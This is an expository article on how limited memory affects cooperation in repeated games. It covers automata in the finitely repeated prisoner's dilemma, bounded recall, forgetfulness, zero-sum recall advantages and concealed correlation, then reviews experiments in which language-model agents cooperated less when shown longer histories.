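Their proof uses the puzzle of choosing triples from a given collection so that each item on a list is in exactly one of them. In a game that illustrates the idea, chance picks one of six items, which the player sees and forgets. The player then names one of three triples, {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} or {4, 5, 6}, and wins if it contains the item.

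- *With no splits*, the player has to name the same triple every time and wins half the time.
- *With one split*, the player can remember which of two groups the item was in. If the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, the player always wins. If they are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the player wins five times out of six.

With 3*m* items and *m* − 1 splits, the player can always win only if *m* of the triples cover every item exactly once, so finding the best splits means solving the puzzle. The oracle is little help because all the difficulty lies in deciding what to remember. Once the groups are fixed, playing well is already easy, since the player names the triple that contains the most items in the current group.

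Adding memory one split at a time can also fail. Suppose a player sees a coin toss, forgets it, and then has to name the result on two occasions, earning 1 only if both answers are right. With no memory of the toss, the player can say "heads" both times and win half the time. Remembering the toss on only one occasion does not help, because the other answer is still right only half the time. Remembering it on both occasions wins every time. A designer who tests one split at a time, and keeps only those that raise the payoff, would reject the first split and so never reach the combination that always wins.

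## Limited memory in repeated games

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can reward or punish each other for what happened earlier. They need memory to do this, but players who remember everything can also count the rounds, which destroys cooperation in the best-known repeated game.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a known end

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. One player's payoffs are:

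| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Suppose they play ten rounds and both know this. In round ten there is no later round to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier round. Every Nash equilibrium of the game leads to constant defection, which gives each player 10 instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* contrasts this with experiments, in which real players achieve some cooperation.

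### Players who cannot count to the last round

Neyman's explanation is that players have limited memory. He models a player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends only on the current one and on what the other player just did. For example, the *grim trigger* strategy needs two states. It cooperates in the first until the other player defects, then moves to the second and defects forever.

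Suppose a player faces a grim trigger for ten rounds. Its total payoff depends on when it first defects:

| First defection | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 30 |
| Round 10 | 31 |
| Round 9 | 29 |
| Round 8 | 27 |

A player gains only by defecting in the last round, so its machine has to cooperate nine times and then defect. The other player cooperates every time and nothing else outside the machine indicates the round, so the machine needs ten states, one for each round. A machine with nine states would have to reuse one in which it cooperates, and would then loop and never defect. If both machines have between two and nine states, two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium, and each player gets 30. They cooperate for much the same reason as the forgetful Bobble, which could not tell the trial from the live round.

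Limiting one player's memory can be enough to sustain cooperation for most of the game. Suppose the first player has only eight states and the second can count to ten. The first plays grim trigger and gets 27, while the second cooperates for nine rounds, defects in the tenth, and gets 31. The first would do better by defecting in round nine, but it cannot count that far. The latest it can defect is round eight, which also gives it 27. The limited player gets less than its opponent, but much more than the 10 it would get if both could count.

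Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that machines can cooperate even when they have far more states than the game has rounds. For every whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *Tᵏ* states, some mixed-strategy equilibrium gives average payoffs within 1/*k* of the payoffs from full cooperation. Aumann and Sorin's *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989) gives the example of a million states for 100 rounds.

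A machine with a million states could easily count to 100 if it had nothing else to remember, so the players have to keep each other's memory full. Suppose, for example, that one player opens with a random string of 15 moves, and the other must then repeat a 29-round pattern that depends on the string. Reading the 32,768 possible strings and repeating a different pattern after each takes about 983,000 states. The remaining 17,000 are enough to count to the last round after fewer than 1% of the strings. The machine could free more states by ignoring some strings, but it would then play the wrong pattern after those and be punished for most of the game. In a long enough game, the patterns can consist almost entirely of cooperation.

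If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and fast enough, the machines can carry out any strategy, and constant defection is again the only outcome. Neyman later extended the result to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, where the limit on the number of states has to grow more slowly than exponentially for only one of the two machines.

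The memory limit has to be imposed on the players. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) studied players who choose their own machines, care first about their payoff and then about using fewer states, and can reconsider their choice at every stage. He showed that they cannot sustain cooperation even if the game never ends. For example, two grim triggers playing each other never use their punishing state, so each player would save memory by removing it. Without that state, the machine always cooperates and the other player can exploit it.

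### Forgetting grudges

Neyman's theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it, since two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium. Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which rational players must cooperate, following up a 1978 calculation by Aumann, Mordecai Kurz and Jonathan Cave. In an endless prisoner's dilemma where each player recalls only the other's last move, a player has eight strategies, because each of the two opening moves can be combined with four ways of responding. Repeatedly deleting every strategy that is never better than some other strategy, and sometimes worse, leaves only *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

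Aumann and Sorin's theorem concerns *games with common interests*, in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. The prisoner's dilemma is not one of them, because each player would most like to defect against a cooperator. Players can get stuck even when their interests agree completely, as in one of Aumann and Sorin's examples, where both receive the payoff shown:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
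|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both always play Middle, they get 2 each, and neither can gain by changing alone.

Aumann and Sorin add a small chance that each player follows a fixed rule instead of playing rationally. The rule has *bounded recall*, meaning that it depends only on the other player's last few moves, and every rule that always plays the same action must be possible. In a long game, every equilibrium in pure strategies then gives both players nearly the best payoff. Suppose they are stuck on Middle and the row player starts playing Top every round. The column player concludes that she is facing a fixed rule and experiments to find out which one. She loses little by this, because her experiments soon stop affecting the rule's moves. She discovers that Left gives a payoff of 3 and keeps playing it. The row player therefore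 gains by switching to Top, so staying on Middle was not an equilibrium.

The argument fails if some of the rules permanently punish a past move. Suppose one of them plays Top until the column player has played Left once, and then plays Bottom forever. When she sees Top, she assigns probability *g* to facing this rule. Staying on Middle gives her 1 a round, while trying Left gives her 3(1 − *g*) a round in the long run. If *g* is above 2/3, she stays on Middle. The row player would then get only 1 a round from Top, so both players continue to get 2 a round.

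The rational players in this theorem remember everything, and they benefit because the irrational players they might meet forget. The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. It fails if players can remember their own moves, because they can then punish today because they punished yesterday. It fails with three players, because two can remind each other to keep punishing the third. It also fails for mixed strategies. In a very simple game, Aumann and Sorin find mixed equilibria with payoffs anywhere between zero and the payoff from full cooperation.

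### When forgetting weakens punishment, and when it strengthens it

Punishment can fail if the victim forgets the offence. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj (2011), in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, study companies and managers who forget, and find that forgetting can either hinder or help cooperation.

The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate both effects. A player gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 points in a round of mutual defection afterwards. If the victim forgets the offence with probability *f* before it can respond, the expected loss is 2(1 − *f*), so defecting raises the player's expected payoff if *f* is above 1/2. With five rounds of punishment, defecting is worthwhile only if *f* is above 9/10, but the victim then has to remember for five rounds why it is punishing.

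By contrast, Thomadsen and Bhardwaj find that forgetfulness can make severe punishments credible and deviations less effective. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a memory can limit the damage from punishment by defecting, which always gets it at least 1 a round. This is its *minmax* payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold it if it responds as well as possible. If a player defects and then forgets having done so, it expects no punishment, cooperates in the next round, and gets 0. The punisher gets 4 in that round, so it has good reason to carry out the threat. Compared with cooperating throughout, the defector gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the second. This supports cooperation only if the forgetful player does not mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack and retaliate.

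In these examples, forgetting by the victim undermines cooperation, while forgetting by the offender supports it. Thomadsen and Bhardwaj show that forgetful players can sometimes cooperate where players with perfect recall cannot.

### Remembering less than one's opponent

A player does not always need as much memory as its opponent. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that in an endless prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a fixed strategy based on the last *n* rounds gains nothing by remembering more than *n* rounds itself. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove that it can sometimes remember even less. They need two conditions:

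- The opponent's strategy is *reactive*, meaning that it depends only on the player's last *n* moves and not on the opponent's own.
- The game is *additive*, meaning that each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own move and another that depends on the opponent's.

The player then has a best reply that depends only on its own last *n* − 1 moves.

The prisoner's dilemma above is additive, since each player starts with a payoff of 1, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Suppose the opponent always cooperates after the player cooperates, and cooperates with probability *q* after the player defects. Here *n* is 1, so the player needs no memory. It gets 3 a round by always cooperating and 1 + 3*q* by always defecting, and any mix of the two gives a weighted average of these payoffs. Always cooperating is best if *q* is at most 2/3.

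The proof for longer memories splits cycles of moves into shorter ones. A deterministic best reply eventually repeats a cycle of moves. If the reply needs *n* moves of memory, the cycle contains two points where the last *n* − 1 moves are the same but the next move is different. Cutting the cycle at those points and rejoining the ends produces two shorter cycles. In an additive game, the original cycle's payoff is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them has at least as high a payoff. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle that needs only *n* − 1 moves of memory.

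Both conditions are necessary. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 8 instead of 4, the game would not be additive. Alternating between cooperation and defection against tit-for-tat would give an average payoff of 4, compared with 3 for constant cooperation, and a player needs to remember its own last move to alternate. The game must also have no known end. Lin, Tang and colleagues show that in a finitely repeated game, no fixed amount of memory may be enough for a best reply to a strategy based on the last *k* rounds.

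The result also makes equilibria easier to find. To check a reactive strategy with *n* = 3 in the donation game, researchers need to compare it with only 16 alternatives instead of 256. In a follow-up, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, describe every symmetric equilibrium for *n* = 1. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma above, their conditions give three kinds:

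- *Cooperative:* the strategy always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates after a defection with probability at most 2/3.
- *Defecting:* it always defects after a defection, and cooperates after cooperation with probability at most 1/3.
- *Equalising:* it is exactly 1/3 more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so its opponent earns the same whatever it does.

None of this makes forgetting an advantage, since a player facing a fixed strategy is effectively alone.

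### Shorter memory in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, shorter memory can put a player at a disadvantage. Suppose two players repeat *matching pennies*, in which each picks heads or tails and the first wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. Each uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing a deterministic plan at random before play begins and then following it. A player who recalls *n* rounds can see 4ⁿ different recent histories and always responds to the same one in the same way. An opponent with a long enough memory can learn these responses and then predict every move.

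The opponent needs an enormous advantage to do this, because the player can hide its pattern. In a proof of a 1988 theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Neyman lets the player draw a random cycle of moves that is much longer than the opponent's memory. The player needs to remember only enough recent moves to recognise its place in the cycle. For example, a player who recalls 30 rounds can repeat a random cycle of 1,000 moves. The player could lose its place if any stretch of 30 moves occurred twice in the cycle, but the chance of that is less than one in 2,000. An opponent who recalls 100 rounds never has the whole cycle in memory.

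Lehrer proved that, in the limit, the player with the longer memory gains nothing unless its recall grows exponentially with the other's. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proves a similar result for machines, where a polynomial advantage in size gives no benefit in the limit. With a large enough exponential advantage, however, the larger machine can hold the smaller one to the payoff it would get if it announced each move in advance, which in matching pennies means losing nearly every round.

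The length of the game matters too, since even unlimited memory is useless if the game ends before a player can learn the pattern. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) gives an explicit formula for the value of a long repeated game in terms of the single-round game, the number of rounds and the players' recall.

These losses depend on the ban on new coin tosses. A player who can toss a fair coin every round breaks even in matching pennies without any memory.

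The same weakness can be an advantage when interests are only partly opposed. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* pairs a finite automaton with a player of unlimited ability. In a zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold the automaton to the payoff it can guarantee itself. In other games, the automaton can sometimes "blackmail" the unlimited player, who does best by working out the automaton's strategy and adapting to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the automaton could cooperate in slightly more than one round out of three, defect in the rest, and punish any defection by the other player with a long enough spell of defection. The unlimited player would then do best to cooperate in every round, earning a little over 1 per round, while the automaton would earn almost 3.67.

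### Secret coordination against a forgetful opponent

When several players act against one, a difference in memory can let them coordinate secretly. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a three-player version of matching pennies equivalent to the heads-or-tails calling game. In that game, the two callers can guarantee 1/4 with independent coins and 1/2, the TMECor value, with a shared secret coin.

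If all three players remember everything, repeating the game does not help the callers, because the opponent also knows any past event they could use as a shared coin. But suppose the callers recall 100 rounds and the opponent recalls only five. The first caller tosses a coin in each of the first 100 rounds to choose a call. From then on, both callers repeat whatever the first caller called 100 rounds earlier. Their calls always match, and the opponent can't predict them because she has forgotten the earlier call. The callers win half the time, as they would with a secret shared coin.

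She can counter this by using her own moves as notes. If she names the face she wants to remember, she can see it five rounds later and name it again. To carry one call across 100 rounds, she has to name it 20 times. Only the last is a guess she knows to be right, and the others are right half the time by luck. Even if she does this perfectly, her success rate rises only from 50% to 52.5%. If the callers recalled only ten rounds, she would need two namings per call and would be right 75% of the time. The callers would then win no more than they could by flipping independent coins.

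The callers can coordinate only as far as their shared memory allows. If each recalls *k* rounds, they have 2*k* past calls in common, and each of these can serve as at most one coin toss. An opponent who recalls many more rounds than this will see the callers reuse the same tosses. Bavly and Peretz measure coordination by *mutual information*, the number of bits that one caller's move reveals about the other's. It is 0 for independent coins and 1 for a shared coin. If the opponent recalls *m* rounds, they prove that the callers' average coordination per round is at most

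2 log₂|*A*| × *k*/*m*,

where |*A*| is the number of possible combinations of moves by all three players, here eight. The limit in the calling game is therefore 6*k*/*m* bits. When all three have long memories, this implies the following limits on the callers' winnings:

| Opponent's recall as a multiple of the callers' | Most the callers can win per round |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.45 |
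| 60 | 0.34 |
| 600 | 0.28 |

As the multiple grows without limit, the callers' winnings fall to at most 1/4. If the opponent's recall is exponentially longer than theirs, she can predict them and they win almost nothing.

*Correlation through bounded recall strategies*, an earlier paper by Peretz, examines when two players can hide their coordination from an observer with bounded recall. As Bavly and Peretz state its result, for any multiple of the players' recall, there is a game in which an opponent with that much recall still does little better than against a shared coin. One can build such a game by giving one caller many equivalent ways to make the same call, so that each call adds more to the callers' shared memory. *Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality* shows that punishers with strong memories can coordinate punishers with weak ones and conceal this from an opponent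 whose memory is in between.

This matters beyond zero-sum games because the threat of punishment sustains agreements in repeated games. If the other players can secretly coordinate against a forgetful player, they can push its payoff below its ordinary minmax level and enforce agreements it would otherwise break. Such an agreement may benefit everyone, or it may be one the forgetful player would never have accepted with a better memory.

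### Whose forgetting helps whom

| Who has limited memory | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|
| One or both players in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end | Both can gain, and a player who can still count gains more |
| Irrational players in a game with common interests | Rational players on both sides gain |
| The victim of a defection | The defector gains, and both lose if cooperation collapses |
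| The defector | The punisher gains, and both can gain if this deters defection |
| A player facing a fixed reactive strategy in an additive game | Nobody, as long as the player recalls *n* − 1 of its own moves |
| One side of a zero-sum game | The other side gains, but only with exponentially more memory |
| A player whom several others want to punish | The punishers gain |

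## What longer memory does to cooperation among language-model agents

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so developers who want an agent to remember a repeated game put the record of past rounds into its prompt. They can set exactly how much the agent recalls by choosing how many rounds to include.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that agents often cooperate less when they can see more of this record. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in four games. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and each agent saw between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. It reasoned in writing before it chose an action. The agents knew that there was a 99% chance of another round each time, so they could not reason backwards from a known end. The games were:

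- *Prisoner's dilemma*, with two players and the usual temptation to defect.
- *Public goods game*. Three players each start a round with 1 point, which they can keep or put into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players share it equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but contributors get back only half of their own point.
- *Traveller's dilemma*. Two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
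- *Trust game*. Two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. One of them can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets nothing.

In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with two. The drop ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of 39. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 90% of the time at every history length from two rounds up. The table gives the percentage of cooperative actions in six of the 28 combinations.

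| Game and model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| Public goods, Llama-4-Scout-17B | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
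| Trust game, Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Having no memory usually hurt cooperation too. Agents with no history cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* explains that a player without any record can use only unconditional strategies. Such a player therefore cannot reward or punish. With just one round of history, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

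Payoffs do not always fall as much as cooperation does. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, apparently because both agents settled on claiming 4. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B's payoff fell from 9.78 to 4.75, close to the 4 it would get from constant defection.

### Strategic gain or reasoning failure

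Short memory could help these agents in two ways. It could bring a *strategic gain*, in which others treat an agent better because they know it forgets, as Alice did with Bobble. It could also protect an agent from a *reasoning failure*, in which the agent does worse with a longer record because it handles that record badly.

The experiment's design leaves little room for a strategic gain from forgetting. Liu and colleagues told each agent how many rounds it could see, but not how many its partner could see, so no agent could respond to its partner's forgetting.

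Agents with longer memory still had a reason to cooperate. Press and Dyson showed that an agent gains nothing by using more rounds of history than its partner's strategy does, so any cooperative equilibrium between agents that see two rounds is still available when both see 80. This does not explain why agents with long histories more often end up defecting.

### Removing the written reasoning

The best evidence for a reasoning failure comes from runs in which the agents gave only an action, without writing out any reasoning. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and unchanged in seven. Some of the differences were very large. In the trust game, for example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning and 100% when it did not. A strategic gain cannot explain these differences, because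 the rules, the payoffs and the length of the history were the same in both conditions.

However, removing the reasoning did not make the agents handle a long history well. Gemma-3-12B stopped contributing to the public good, down from 53% with reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 90.6% to 1.6% as its history grew from two rounds to 80. Without reasoning, some models seem to follow a fixed habit that is cooperative in some games but not in others.

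Some runs in these data may also be in the wrong column. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B contributed 0% of the time with two rounds of history, 79% with three and 0% with five. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, to values close to their results with reasoning. Such an error would not affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

### Replacing the record

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content reduces cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation in the trust game.

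| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | 40 invented, 40 real | Only 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% |

All five models cooperated more with a long, friendly record than with a short real one. Length alone therefore does not make models cooperate less, and a long memory can support cooperation if the rounds in it are cooperative. In the traveller's dilemma, invented defections reduced cooperation in some models. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when all the invented rounds were cooperative, but only 3.1% when they included defections. Both Llama models cooperated about 100% of the time in either case.

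The agents in this test responded reasonably to false evidence, since a sensible player would also trust a partner that had cooperated for 78 rounds more than one that had defected for 78.

### Pairing long memories with short ones

In another test, an agent that saw two rounds of history played the trust game with one that saw 80. The agent with the shorter history cooperated more with all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, it cooperated 32.3% of the time and its partner 4.2%. Both agents played the same game, so the gap suggests that seeing more of it made the partner defect more. But the agent with the shorter history was always Player 1, and the trust game gives the two players different payoffs, so their roles may explain part of the gap.

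The public goods game does not have this problem, and we can also use it to check whether forgetting helped. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with two rounds of history played with two that had 80, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they each contributed 5.0% of the time. Its share of the pool was 0.5 × (0.377 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.24 a round, and it kept another 0.62, for a total of 0.86. The other two earned 1.19 each. Unlike Bobble, this agent lost by forgetting, because with 80 rounds of history it could have expected at least 1.03, the average in groups where everyone had a long history.

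The lone short-memory agent also lost with Mistral-7B, but it gained with Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose long-memory agents contributed about 90% of the time in mixed groups and 46% when grouped only with each other. Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious, and cooperation seems to have spread in the same way in these mixed groups. But the partners did not know that the agent forgot, so they could respond only to what it did.

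### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also counted words in more than 378,000 reasoning texts. With 80 rounds of history, forward-looking terms such as "future" and "reputation" made up 50% of the terms they tracked in the ten combinations that stayed cooperative, and 34% in the other 18. The rest were terms about risk, retaliation and past patterns. Cooperation could as easily have caused this difference as resulted from it, because agents that are already cooperating have more reason to write about continuing to do so.

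They therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 forward-looking reasoning texts from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in the three games it was not trained on: from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveller's dilemma.

The model may have learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate. The researchers selected the texts for their style of reasoning, not for the action, but 98% of the texts with this style ended in cooperation. Games against a partner that always defects would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that thinks ahead should soon stop cooperating with such a partner, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

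### What kind of failure it is

One of the published reasoning texts shows how a long record can keep an agent from changing its strategy. At round 256 of a trust game, a Gemma-3-12B agent with 80 rounds of history wrote that its partner kept defecting and concluded, "No change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior." With only two rounds of history, the same model switched to cooperation to break a run of defections.

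Defecting is correct against a partner that always defects, but this partner was a copy of the same model, probably drawing the same conclusion from the same record. An agent would lose at most 40 points by cooperating for ten rounds without a response. With a 99% chance of another round each time, a return to lasting cooperation would be worth about 600 points. Trying to restore cooperation is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a one in 15 chance of success, and nothing in the agent's text suggests that it made this comparison.

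I would call this a reasoning failure that the two agents produce together. If the partner would not respond to ten rounds of cooperation, each agent's defection is the best reply to the other's. The situation resembles that of the lone player who gained a memory and then got stuck in a bad equilibrium because no single change could help.

To test for a strategic gain, researchers could tell some agents that their partner sees only two rounds and leave others uninformed. This information might help or hurt cooperation, because a partner that soon forgets an offence is quick to forgive but also easier to exploit.

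### People who see a short record

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found a similar pattern in people. They had 368 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, in which students were re-paired anonymously each round. A screen showed what each pair had done in their last 0 to 4 meetings, and the students had no other record of their partner's behavior to use.

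With no record, cooperation fell to about 10%. It was highest when students saw a record of two meetings, at about 60% in the second half of the experiment, which was significantly higher than with no meetings or with four. Liu and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that an "excessively long" memory harms cooperation, but the longest record was only four meetings. The experiment therefore did not test the range from five to 80 rounds, where cooperation declined in many of the models.

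Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation makes people less likely to defect for a quick gain, but people also react more strongly to past defections than to past cooperation. In their model, a student who cooperates conditionally does so with probability

(*n*/*L*)^(α*L*) × (1 − σ^*L*),

where *L* is the number of meetings on the screen, *n* is how often the partner cooperated in them, and the fitted values are α ≈ 0.097 and σ ≈ 0.30. As the record grows from two meetings to four, this probability rises from 0.91 to 0.99 if the partner always cooperated, but falls from 0.80 to 0.76 if the partner cooperated half the time.

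The students knew the rule for what the screen showed, so each knew that the partner's memory was limited too. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish whether students were responding to their partner's forgetting or using their own record poorly. The comparison with language models is also limited, because only three of the twelve models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reproduced the way human cooperation declines over a repeated dilemma. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* describes models in which perfect memory leads to *more* cooperation, so evolutionary theory does not settle the question either.

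### Other experiments with language models

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found that cooperation fell even more steeply with longer memory in a commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A hundred agents moved around a plane and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Average cooperation was 90% when they remembered no past rounds, 26% with one, 14% with two and 8% with three. Agents without memory could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which may be why they cooperated so much more than the memoryless agents of Liu and colleagues.

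The decline depended on how the researchers described the agents, which included scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. When the researchers left out the scores, the agents mostly kept cooperating. Since the game was the same in both cases, this also suggests that the decline came from how the model interpreted its record.

Deleting memories partway through a game did not restore cooperation in one experiment, which seems at first to contradict the idea that forgetting helps. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had four models play 20 rounds against a program that always defects. At round 14, they either removed the opponent's defections from the record or cut the record to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation fell by 4 to 7 percentage points, about the same as the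 5-point fall in the group with an unaltered record.

This is weak evidence against a benefit from forgetting, because an agent *should* defect against such an opponent. Cutting the record to three rounds also left three defections in it. A more useful finding is that cooperation fell further among agents that had written reflections on the game, which stayed in their prompts after the deletion. It fell by 8.3 points on average, compared with 2.7 for agents without reflections. Monoli and colleagues conclude that the notes preserved the agents' old conclusions. If so, deleting the record of a quarrel may do little good while the agent's notes about it remain.

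### Agents that summarise

That problem matters for deployed agents because many of them do not keep a complete record. AAIF's *Agent memory* describes how developers shorten long sessions by replacing older material with a summary. The agent program OpenClaw, for example, summarises older messages and keeps recent ones in full. Before summarising, it can prompt the agent to save important facts to a file.

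Summarizing past rounds could help or hurt cooperation. A summary might reduce 40 defections to one sentence, leaving more room for recent cooperation. Or it might record that the partner is untrustworthy and keep that judgment long after an 80-round window would have dropped the evidence for it. Liu and colleagues leave selective forgetting and summaries to future work, but their invented records suggest that a good summary would have to stop old defections from outweighing recent cooperation. Inventing a friendly past to achieve this would make the agent easy to exploit.

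### How far the results carry

The seven models are much weaker than today's best, and the results only partly support the idea that the problem will disappear as models improve. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, stayed cooperative in three of the four games. But GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the trust game fell from 92.7% to 7.3%, a larger drop than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight frontier models on tasks where a model lost nothing by helping a teammate, and concluded that greater intelligence alone will not solve coordination.

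*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found a 48-fold difference in how often they cooperated. The company behind a model explained more of the variation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Anthropic's four frontier models all cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models did so between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. Results from seven open-weight models are therefore a poor guide to how another company's model will behave.

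The wording of the prompt can matter as much as memory. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same character description as either a paragraph or a list. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, this change in format shifted cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the prompt presented the history usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points, but Ye and colleagues did not vary the history's length. Liu and colleagues used essentially one prompt for all their games, so other wordings might produce a larger or smaller decline.

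Each combination had only three runs, and some results varied widely between them. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 points. This average probably combines runs that stayed cooperative with runs where cooperation collapsed. The overall pattern is much more reliable than any single figure, because it appears in many combinations of model and game.

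Monoli and colleagues tested newer models in games of only 20 rounds, and Ye and colleagues in games of only ten. To find out whether a current model has the problem, a developer would need to run it for hundreds of rounds, with the memory system it will actually use, against partners that sometimes defect.
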